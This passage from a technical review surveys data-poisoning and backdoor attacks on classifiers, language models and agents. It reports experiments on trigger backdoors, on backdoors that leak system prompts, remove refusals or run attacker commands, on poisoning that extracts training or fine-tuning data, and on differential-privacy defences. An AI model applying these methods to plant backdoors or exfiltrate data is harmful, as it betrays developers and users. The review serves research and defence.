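Most of the taxonomies mix the attacker's goal with the attack's effect on the model. Barreno and colleagues define the security violation by what the attacker causes, but specificity by what the attacker intends. Cinà and colleagues list the violation "caused by the attack" under the attacker's goal. This does no harm in a laboratory, where the attacker is a researcher who has stated the goal and can measure the result. But an investigator with a misbehaving model and no suspect has only the learned effect as evidence, and would have to guess the goal.

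The same learned effect can serve different purposes. Huang and colleagues give two possible motives for the attack that makes SpamBayes reject legitimate mail. A spammer might want annoyed users to switch the filter off and see the spammer's adverts, while a business owner might want a competitor to stop receiving orders. The two attacks could produce identical filters, in which case no test of the filter would show which attacker was responsible.

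In another of their cases, the class of the attack depends on which meaning of "effect" one uses. The target was a monitor that learns the normal traffic on a large network and raises an alarm when something unusual happens. The attacker added traffic during training so that the monitor would later miss a flood of traffic meant to knock out a service. The monitor had learned to overlook something harmful, which is an integrity violation. If the flood succeeded, the service's users would lose access to it, which is a loss of availability.

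How bad a learned effect is depends on where people use the model. *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, a response to an earlier draft of NIST's taxonomy, gives the example of a hat that fools a vision system. If the system controls access, a hat made to fool it creates a security violation. In a store, the same hat raises only a robustness concern. It concludes that the wearer's intentions do not determine whether an outcome is a security violation. Similarly, a lorry misread by the vehicle classifier matters little if the classifier is sorting an archive, but could lead to deaths if it is warning a checkpoint.

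Barreno and colleagues allow for this with a separate cost function that assigns a number to each combination of an input, its true label and the label the classifier gave it. That number can be small for the archive and huge for the checkpoint when the classifier labels a lorry civilian, even though the model and its error rate are the same. For simplicity, they assume that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. That assumption fails when an attacker plants a backdoor and never uses it, because the defender may spend a great deal on finding and removing it while the attacker gains nothing.

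Fendley and colleagues separate intention from result most clearly. They record the behaviour the attacker wants as one of the attacker's choices, and measure how often the model produces it, how well the model does on clean inputs, and whether the behaviour survives further training. Their scheme doesn't cover the consequences of that behaviour, and no scheme that looks only at the model can. For example, a lawyer who asks what mistake a poisoned system might cause on a battlefield also needs to know who relied on its output, and for what.

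## Experiments on degraded, misdirected and triggered models

Experiments can show how much of an attack's intended effect a model learns and what else changes. For models that write text, researchers need substitutes for the usual success rate and clean accuracy, and the same attack can look strong or weak depending on which substitutes they choose.

### Early experiments on classifiers

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) tried to worsen a classifier's overall performance. A support vector machine separates two groups of examples with a boundary whose position depends on only a few of them, mostly the ones closest to it. According to a survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one poisoned example was enough to raise the error to between 15% and 20% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. NIST's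 remark that general damage may take a lot of poison was about plain label-flipping. Biggio and his co-authors instead computed where to put the example by solving the attacker's optimisation problem, which required full knowledge of the learning algorithm and the training data.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tried to make a neural network misclassify one particular image. Their poisoned images all carried labels that looked correct, so a person checking the labels would have found nothing wrong. A single poisoned image was enough when the developer used transfer learning, which means retraining part of somebody else's trained network on new data. The attack needed about 50 when the developer trained the whole network. Overall performance did not fall in either case. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable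 Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, extended the attack to networks whose design the attacker does not know.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tried backdoors on handwritten digits before creating the stop-sign backdoor described earlier. Their network matched the best available performance on the user's own validation images but failed on inputs the attacker had chosen. They assumed that the customer pays someone else to train the network, so their attacker controlled the whole training process and had more power than the usual data poisoner.

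### Four payloads in one design

These three experiments are hard to compare because they differ in their models, their data and the attacker's powers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) removed most of those differences by testing four payloads with the same training process. They trained language models of five sizes from scratch, ranging from 604 million to 7 billion weights. Each model read 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Dolma, an open collection of pre-training text. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million. The attacker did not know the model's design and could not influence anything after pre-training.

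The team then used clean data to turn each model into a chatbot. They fine-tuned it on examples of helpful and safe responses, then applied direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without the separate model that other methods need to predict preferences. The team called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both stages.

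Three of the payloads were backdoors. The simplest made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. A response counted as gibberish if its perplexity was over 100. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a judge model assigns to the average token, so a score over 100 means a probability of less than 1%. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity. After both stages of clean training, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, but they were indistinguishable from clean models on prompts without it.

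The second backdoor made the model repeat the text that came before the trigger. In a deployed product, that text could include a company's confidential instructions. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the prompt the model reproduced in the right order, and also took the best score from ten attempts. A handwritten request can also get an unpoisoned model to repeat its prompt, so they compared the backdoor with such a request. The backdoor did slightly worse than the request on the smallest model and better on the larger ones, and its lead grew as the attacker made more attempts. This backdoor also survived. It discloses the current conversation rather than the training data.

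The third attack was meant to remove refusals, so that the chatbot would answer harmful requests when it saw the trigger. This effect did not persist, and a safety classifier found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than the clean ones. However, the trigger often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little training to answer harmful requests coherently, so it remains unclear whether a more capable model would have kept the behaviour.

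The fourth payload had no trigger, which makes it targeted poisoning. The team picked 50 comparisons between competing products and 50 factual comparisons. For the factual ones, the target was always the false answer. They wrote 50 questions for each comparison, used 40 in the poison and kept 10 for testing. The attack succeeded on a question if the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the same answer with the two names swapped. After both stages of clean training, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's answers more than the clean ones did, in both kinds of comparison. In one example, a model with 7 billion weights generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

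This test is easier to pass than the one for gibberish, because a model can rate the attacker's answer above the opposite answer and still write neither when prompted.

Poisoning hardly changed ordinary performance. The unpoisoned models averaged between 47% and 51% on eight standard benchmarks, depending on size, and the team found no significant differences for the poisoned ones. But all these models were fairly weak, as each was trained on only about 5% of the full Dolma collection. The official 7-billion-weight model, trained on all of it, scored 63%.

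Zhang and colleagues looked for the lowest effective poisoning rate only with the gibberish payload, their strongest. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after the clean training. The other payloads that survived this training may well need a higher rate.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider could probably control 0.1% of the training data. They take Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, multiply it by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of their training data, and get about 0.27%. Even if someone could edit every article, the same calculation with Wikipedia's much smaller share of Dolma 3 gives only about 0.004%. At that level the gibberish attack would probably still work, but nobody has shown that the other payloads would.

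### A constant number of documents

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, but developers usually train larger models on more. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, attacks get harder as models grow, because 0.1% of a larger dataset is more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

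The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

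The payload was again gibberish after a trigger. Gibberish does no harm in itself, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it during pre-training, before the model had learned to follow instructions. On 300 test prompts, they compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The attack stayed about as strong even though the poisoning rate fell more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution. It probably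 also helps that no clean example contradicts the poisoned ones, as with the mark on the roof.

The team repeated the test with a second payload, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar success rates, whatever the poisoning rate. In a related run, the backdoored Pythia scored within about one percentage point of the original on each of the standard benchmarks.

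Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the language switch through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. That attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

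The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only while the other training settings stay the same. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the weights. Cutting it to a sixteenth of its highest setting on GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step also made each one less effective, perhaps because the model then gets fewer steps in which to learn the behaviour.

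A model can produce gibberish or switch languages without judging a situation or saying something false and plausible. Souly and colleagues describe their payloads as a narrow subset and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive a real chatbot's training, though *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* mistakenly cites them as having shown that they do. In a small imitation of safety training, fine-tuning Pythia to answer German questions in English reduced the success of the language-switch backdoor to almost nothing.

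### Payloads that needed more than 250 documents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies complex behaviour in agents, language models whose output runs as commands on a computer. The payload is a command the attacker chooses. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then put each model through three stages of clean training to make it a working agent.

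One trigger is a rare feature that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, and the other is an ordinary feature that can appear in the user's own request. If attacks are classified by who has to supply the feature, as suggested earlier, the second lies close to the border between a backdoor and targeted poisoning. The ordinary trigger was also far more effective. On the largest model, it produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for the rare one.

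Those headline figures depend on allowing 32 attempts per prompt. With a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The researchers justify the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for this payload, but it makes the result hard to compare with a success rate per prompt. It also hides how much the behaviour varies between prompts. If every attempt with the rare trigger had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed for over 40% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, which suggests that some prompts set off the behaviour repeatedly and most never do.

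Performance on clean inputs again did not reveal the poisoning. After pre-training, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On ordinary command-line tasks, the finished agents never produced the attacker's command.

With 250 documents, the agent payload had a success rate of zero in every configuration the researchers tried. Their documents were about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held roughly an eighth as much text as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. But even 2,500 of them, which held slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, produced the command for at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of training, with 32 attempts per prompt.

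In the runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, success did not rise or fall steadily with model size. With the rare trigger, the finished agents produced the command for 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion weights, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion, though each model had read about 25 tokens per weight. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied a lot, with the ordinary trigger's success on the middle-sized model ranging from 24% to 84%. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute that a constant number of poisoned documents works across model sizes for this payload. The wording of the poison also matters. A second kind of poisoned document, used at the same 0.1% rate with the ordinary trigger on the largest model, reached only 3.2%.

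Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found a threshold for the number of poisoned examples needed to install a similar payload through fine-tuning. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, so this is not data poisoning in the narrow sense, but the attack still works through the training examples. They did 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and installation became common from about 1,000.

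Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. Their evidence is thinner than that of Souly and colleagues, because they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Souly study. They also show that the share affects whether a backdoor stays inactive without its trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors rarely activated without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, this was true of only 7 of 27. Near the threshold, success depended heavily on chance. Four runs on the same amounts of data ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training losses were almost equal.

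Poisoning a large share of the training data can also achieve very little. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test that poisoned 10% of the preference pairs used for direct preference optimisation. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on a model with 2.8 billion weights and 7% of the time on one with 7 billion. Both models had learned to favour the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to new prompts.

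None of the models these teams trained from scratch has more than 13 billion weights. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* predicts that much larger models will be at least as vulnerable, because the attacks' success rate rose with size across its three models, but concedes that nobody has confirmed this.

### Changed preferences and medical misinformation

Targeted poisoning of language models has had more mixed results. Graf and colleagues, who measured how often planted comments reach training data, also tested how such comments affect a model. They reused three of the product comparisons from Zhang and colleagues and trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights. Without poison, the largest model favoured the attacker's side in 52.5% of test cases, which is close to chance. It did so in 63.7% of cases when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, and in 71.5% when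 0.1% were.

Clean fine-tuning then removed most of the difference. The largest model ended up 2.6 percentage points above its clean counterpart at the highest rate and 2.3 points above it at the lowest. With only 20 held-out cases for each comparison, gaps of that size are hard to tell from zero. The smallest model kept more of the effect, 7.4 points out of 18.6, whereas in the agent experiments the larger models kept more. This result also fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' finding that altered preferences last through fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion weights. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, which may explain some of the disagreement.

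Poison added to the fine-tuning data may not be followed by any clean fine-tuning. *PoisonForge* (2026) measures attacks on single tasks, such as writing a certain kind of text, in three open chatbots with 7 to 9 billion weights. On one task, average success rates ran from 16% to 67%, depending on the model and the form of the poison. In a separate test on one of the models, the researchers doubled the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20, which was 2% of the fine-tuning set. The success rate rose in seven of eight configurations, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%.

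In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into a language model's training data at a rate of 0.001%. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

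The rise is modest, and it comes from prompts designed to bring out bad answers. But no trigger was involved, so anyone who asks about the subject could get the errors. The benchmarks probably missed them because a general language test contains few questions on any particular treatment, just as an overall accuracy figure would miss the army lorry. Counts in the study's supplementary information show that the names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical concepts in The Pile, a large open text collection, so there is very little accurate text to offset what an attacker writes about one of them.

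### Why general damage is the most visible

Far fewer researchers have tried to make a language model worse across the board. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. They define the damage at poisoning rate ε as

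Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

where the two P's are the perplexities of the poisoned and the clean model. Because they were after overall degradation, they used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies do.

A simple argument predicts how Δ should grow. Take a model with one weight, θ, and let θ₀ be its best value on clean data. Near θ₀ the clean loss is a shallow bowl:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½h(θ − θ₀)²

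Here h measures how steeply the bowl curves. The poisoned examples have a loss of their own, with slope g at θ₀. If they make up a small share ε of the data, training settles where the two pulls balance, at about θ₀ − εg/h. Putting that value into the formula for the bowl gives the rise in clean loss:

½h(εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h)

The weight moves in proportion to the poisoning rate ε, but the damage grows with ε², because the loss curve is flat at its minimum. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, ε² is one millionth. Halder and colleagues prove this for any number of weights, provided the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a proper minimum.

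Real language models did not follow this rule. The measured damage fitted Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where C is a constant, but the exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues propose that the cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out some poison but also loses some of that information, and the best balance between the two changes as the amount of poison increases.

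They work this out exactly for a simplified regression model in which a number q describes the tail (a larger q means fewer extreme examples). The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of features stays in fixed proportion to the number of examples, and 2 − 2/q if data are abundant. For q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the poison a hundredfold would reduce the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. They hypothesize that the result extends to real language models.

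For any positive exponent, the damage shrinks as the poisoned share of the training data falls, but a backdoor's success rate stays roughly level, at least for backdoors that produce gibberish.

| Experiment | Effect | Model | Poisoned data | Attack result | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and co-authors | Worse overall | Support vector machine | One example | Error of 15–20% | The same measurement |
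| Halder and colleagues | Worse overall | Language models | Larger shares than in backdoor studies | Perplexity rises as a power of the share | The same measurement |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Misreads one image | Image classifier | One image, or about 50 in full training | Controls the label of the chosen image | Not degraded |
| Alber and colleagues | Medical errors | Language model | 0.001% of the data | Harmful completions up 4.8% | Benchmarks unchanged |
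| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 604 million to 7 billion weights | 0.1% of tokens | Up to 100% of triggered prompts | Indistinguishable from clean |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion weights | 250 documents | Perplexity up by more than 200 | Coherent without the trigger |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Runs a command after a trigger | 4 billion weights | 0.1% of tokens | 50.9% per attempt with the ordinary trigger | 58.5%, against 58.3% for clean |

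An attack's class is a good guide to its effect on ordinary performance. Indiscriminate poisoning is designed to lower it, so the damage shows up in routine tests, while the other attacks in these experiments nearly always left it intact.

An attack's class does not reliably predict how much data the attacker needs. All the backdoors have triggers, but one succeeded with 250 documents and another failed with ten times as many. The difficulty of the behaviour, the stage of training and the amount of clean training that follows seem to matter more than whether there is a trigger.

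Even general damage from poisoning is hard to identify without a suitable model for comparison. Souly and colleagues tested one of their backdoored Llama models on a set of easy science questions. It answered 75% correctly, compared with 95% for the original chatbot and 50% for a version fine-tuned on the same number of examples with no poison. Fine-tuning had made both the backdoored and unpoisoned versions worse, partly because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions. A developer who had only the backdoored model and the original could easily have blamed the poison for the 20-point drop.

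## Poisoning that makes a model give up information

An attacker may poison a model to learn something about the data that other people supplied, rather than to make it give bad answers or obey a trigger, as in those experiments. Short lists of poisoning attacks tend to omit this aim. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) divided earlier work into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, noted that none aimed to compromise privacy, and then designed attacks that did.

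The idea has precedents in computer security, where an attacker who can write to a system often finds a way to read from it. In some older web browsers, for example, an attacker could send a victim a crafted email and use it to read the victim's other messages.

### Membership inference and data extraction

Membership inference, which determines whether a record was in the training set, can reveal something sensitive even if the attacker already has the record. If a model was trained on the records of patients in a medical trial, an attacker who infers that someone's record was included has probably learned that person's diagnosis.

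The attack works because models are often more confident about their training examples than about other data. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies, the risk is greatest for models that fit their training data too closely and for rare records. But a model can be very confident about an easy picture that was never in its training set. To account for this, the attacker can train imitations of the target model, called "shadow models", some with the record and some without, and check which group the target resembles.

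Researchers report the true-positive rate, which is the share of records in the training set that the attacker identifies as members. They also report the false-positive rate, which is the share of records outside the training set that the attacker identifies as members.

Data extraction recovers the content of a record. An attacker can ask a language model for text and collect what comes out, or can give it the words that precede a secret number and rank every possible number by the model's loss. For the second method, the usual measure is exposure:

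exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

N is the number of possible values and r is the true value's position in the attacker's ranking. Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses the attacker needs. Real training sets contain such numbers. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) cites a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

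### One photograph from a secret site

The fourth attacker on the vehicle classifier has a copy of a photograph taken at a secret site and wants to know whether the developer has it too. The photograph shows an army lorry, so any copy the developer has would be labelled "military".

The poison has to increase the influence of the developer's copy of the photograph, meaning how much that copy changes the finished classifier, so that the attacker can tell whether the developer has it. Submitting many correctly labelled copies would be useless, because the classifier would then fit the photograph almost perfectly whether or not the developer had it.

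This is easiest to see in a simpler classifier, which labels a new picture by majority vote among the five most similar training pictures. Suppose the attacker submits four copies of the photograph, two labelled "military" and two "civilian", plus a very slightly altered fifth copy labelled "civilian". If the developer doesn't have the photograph, the attacker's five pictures are the nearest and the vote is 3–2 for "civilian". If the developer does have it, labelled "military", that copy displaces the altered one and the vote is 3–2 for "military". A single query with the photograph therefore reveals whether the developer has it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this works for any odd number of neighbours, as long as no other training picture is as close as the altered copy.

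Neural networks don't have such a clean tie-breaker, so the attacker submits several copies that all carry the same wrong label. The network learns to label the photograph civilian, and the developer's one correct copy becomes an outlier that strongly shifts the network toward the correct label. In one of the team's tests, on a picture of a ship, the unpoisoned models were at least 99.98% confident that it was a ship, whether or not it had been in the training set. With 16 mislabelled copies, the models' confidence was 0% to 2.4% if the correctly labelled picture was absent, and 0.4% to 28.5% if it was present. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the picture had been in the training set.

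With confidences like these, the vehicle classifier would label the photograph "civilian" in both cases. This targeted error is a side effect of the attack, but an investigator who found it could easily mistake it for the attacker's aim.

### The gain in leakage

Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on 250 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images in ten classes. They trained each model on a random half of the set. Eight mislabelled copies of a picture, about 0.03% of the training data, raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, poisoning raised the true-positive rate from 22% to 69%.

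How much the attacker learns also depends on how likely they thought a match was beforehand. Suppose the same rates apply to the vehicle classifier, and the attacker initially thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the developer has the photograph. A positive result would raise that to about 7% without poisoning and 37% with it. At eight copies per photograph, the attacker could use the 500 places to test 62 photographs.

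Poisoning did the most harm to records that had been safe. For the 5% of pictures that were hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning added little for unusual pictures, which were already easy to identify.

The models' overall accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, which a careful developer might notice. But the team attacked all 250 pictures at once, with up to 4,000 mislabelled copies. Attacking one picture would presumably reduce accuracy far less.

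The team also tried to infer an unknown fact about a person whose other details the attacker knew. On Adult, a dataset of 48,842 demographic records, 16 poisoned copies raised the true-positive rate for inferring gender from 1% to 30%, again with 0.1% false positives. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than guessing from correlations in the population, so it had not really revealed anything about the individuals.

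To test data extraction, the researchers hid random six-digit numbers in WikiText-2, a collection of about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and trained small versions of the GPT-2 language model on it. With 64 poisoned insertions, the median number of guesses needed to find a secret fell from 9,018 to 230. This result assumes the attacker can choose the text just before the secret. An attacker who knew that text but could not choose it raised the average exposure from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, while one who could also choose it raised the average to 11.4 bits.

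In a final experiment, the attacker controlled half the training data and targeted everyone else's records. Poisoning raised the attack's true-positive rate from 9% to 16% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This could matter to two hospitals that use cryptography to train a shared model without showing each other their patients' records. The cryptography hides the records during training but doesn't limit what the finished model reveals, and a dishonest hospital can make the model reveal more just by choosing what data it contributes.

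### Attackers who have never seen the record

The attacks in two papers from 2026 require the attacker to know less. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who knows the form of a record, such as the words that introduce a named person's social security number, but not the number itself. The poisoned samples raise the model's loss on wrong numbers, so the true number, which is in the developer's own data, stands out. In the version that uses only data poisoning, the attacker added 100 samples for each of 100 secrets. Depending on the model, between 54 and 100 of the secrets then had a probability above 50%, compared with at most one without poisoning. Average scores on standard benchmarks fell by at most two percentage points, and rose for some models.

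These models went through their training data 20 times, which makes memorising a number much easier. In a test on one secret, 500 or 1,000 poisoned samples worked less well than 100.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, assume an attacker with even less knowledge. The attacker is one of many volunteers who contribute questions and answers for fine-tuning, and knows only the general subject. The poisoned examples teach the model to respond to a request for a question on some topic by producing one, which the attacker hopes will be another contributor's. With 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000, the share of other contributors' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% on one model. With 100 poisoned examples, the gain across eight combinations of model and dataset ranged from almost nothing to more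 than fourfold.

The stolen questions were useful for training a copy of the target model, but poisoning added little to their value. The copy scored 31.0 on a measure of how closely its answers matched the reference answers, compared with 32.5 for the target and 30.3 for a copy trained on questions extracted without poisoning.

### Tampered models that collect fine-tuning data

A model's supplier can try to extract the data that someone else later uses to fine-tune it. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) explains that fine-tuning datasets are tempting targets because they are usually small and valuable, and an attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. These attacks count as weight tampering rather than data poisoning because the victim's dataset contains nothing false.

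Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, edited pre-trained models so that some of their units act as "data traps". When a training example activates such a unit, the update to the unit's weights equals the example's values multiplied by some number, and the update to its bias, another parameter, equals that number. Dividing the weight update by the bias update recovers the example. Later updates would normally overwrite the captured example, so the researchers designed each trap to switch itself off after capturing one.

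They recovered dozens of images and sentences from image and text classifiers, mostly by reading the finished weights. An attacker who could only query the model could still infer membership with 100% accuracy, and could reconstruct whole inputs from simple networks. The tampering lowered test accuracy, and in some fine-tuning runs a trap that failed to close ruined the model. Wen and colleagues, in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), aimed only to improve membership inference through queries. They recommend that model makers publish checksums, which would let users detect an altered copy but wouldn't protect them if the maker had tampered with the original.

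Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, planted a backdoor through ordinary training instead of editing weights by hand. In their attack, the supplier of an open language model trains it to repeat questions from its training data when given a secret instruction. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the customer's questions. From one dataset of 5,000 examples, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word, and 94.9% when the attacker knew their opening words. The backdoored models did as well as clean ones on general tests.

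Furukawa and Oprea tried the same attack on their own mathematics and coding data and recovered less than 5% of the questions, even when they counted near-verbatim matches. The higher figures may therefore depend heavily on the dataset. Both teams found that the model leaks less when fine-tuning trains it to predict only the answers, but some popular software trains it to predict the users' questions as well by default.

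### Prompts and documents the model is reading

A poisoned model can also disclose information that was never in its training data, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed with the backdoor that repeats the current conversation. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), attackers fine-tuned a model on examples that revealed a few common system prompts, the operator's standing instructions to a chatbot. The model generalised from these and also disclosed private prompts that were not in the training data. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) describes a similar attack on systems that look up documents before answering. The attack makes the model output the documents word for word or in paraphrase, and the paraphrase is harder to spot.

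Agents can also leak their users' data. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent disclose confidential user information in more than 80% of attempts. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) presents a backdoored agent that sends stored user data to the attacker's server without the attacker having to question it.

### An integrity violation that serves a breach of confidentiality

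All the data-poisoning attacks above violate both integrity and confidentiality, because the attacker corrupts someone else's model to obtain information. A scheme that allows only one violation per attack therefore omits either the method or the purpose. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats by the role of the data, such as the target of an attack or its vector. The vehicle attack belongs in both of these categories, because the attacker's pictures are the vector and the developer's photograph is the target.

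*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* separates privacy-oriented poisoning from backdoors that manipulate a model's output. This distinction works for membership inference, where the attacker reads small differences in confidence and doesn't need a trigger. It works badly for a chatbot that recites its system prompt when given a trigger, because the manipulated output is itself the leak. Recording method and goal in separate fields, as suggested earlier, would avoid this problem.

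Ordinary performance tests are poor at detecting this kind of poisoning. Testing the vehicle classifier on a mixed set of photographs would show almost nothing wrong, because the only picture it is sure to misclassify is one that the attacker chose.

### What the attacker must know and be able to ask

The membership attack in *Truth Serum* requires the target photograph or a similar one. With only a similar photograph, the true-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. Poisoning helped extract a secret number only if the attacker knew at least eight tokens (about six words) of the text before it.

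Most of these attackers must also be able to query the finished model. If the vehicle classifier runs on a closed military network, the attacker may have altered it and still learn nothing. If outsiders can query it but see only the label, the mislabelled copies help little, because the label is "civilian" either way. But Al Mamun and colleagues cite a later poisoning attack, by Chaudhari and colleagues, designed for an attacker who sees only labels. Extracting text can take many queries. Furukawa and Oprea, for example, sampled roughly 40,000 responses from each model.

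### Differential privacy

The strongest general defence is differential privacy, a definition that Feng and Tramèr credit to Dwork and colleagues (2006). Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

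Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means that no single record can change the outcome much. Let D be the dataset with the secret photograph, D′ the same dataset without it, and S the set of models that would lead the attacker to answer that the photograph was there. The left side is then the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. The inequality holds for every such pair of datasets, including pairs with many poisoned records.

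At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 therefore limits the true-positive rate to about 0.27%. The 59% in *Truth Serum* would require an ε of at least 6.4, because e^6.4 is about 600. At an ε of 9, e^ε is about 8,100 and the inequality no longer rules out anything at that false-positive rate. (Practical methods usually add a small constant, δ, to the right side.)

DP-SGD, the usual method for training with differential privacy, limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds random noise. Many developers choose a large ε because less noise makes the model more accurate and they assume that real attackers will fall well short of the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered model lets an attacker come close to that limit. A guarantee with an ε above 8, which one production system has used, is therefore unsafe if the developer doesn't trust the model's supplier.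 Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the theft of fine-tuning data but often made the model substantially less useful.

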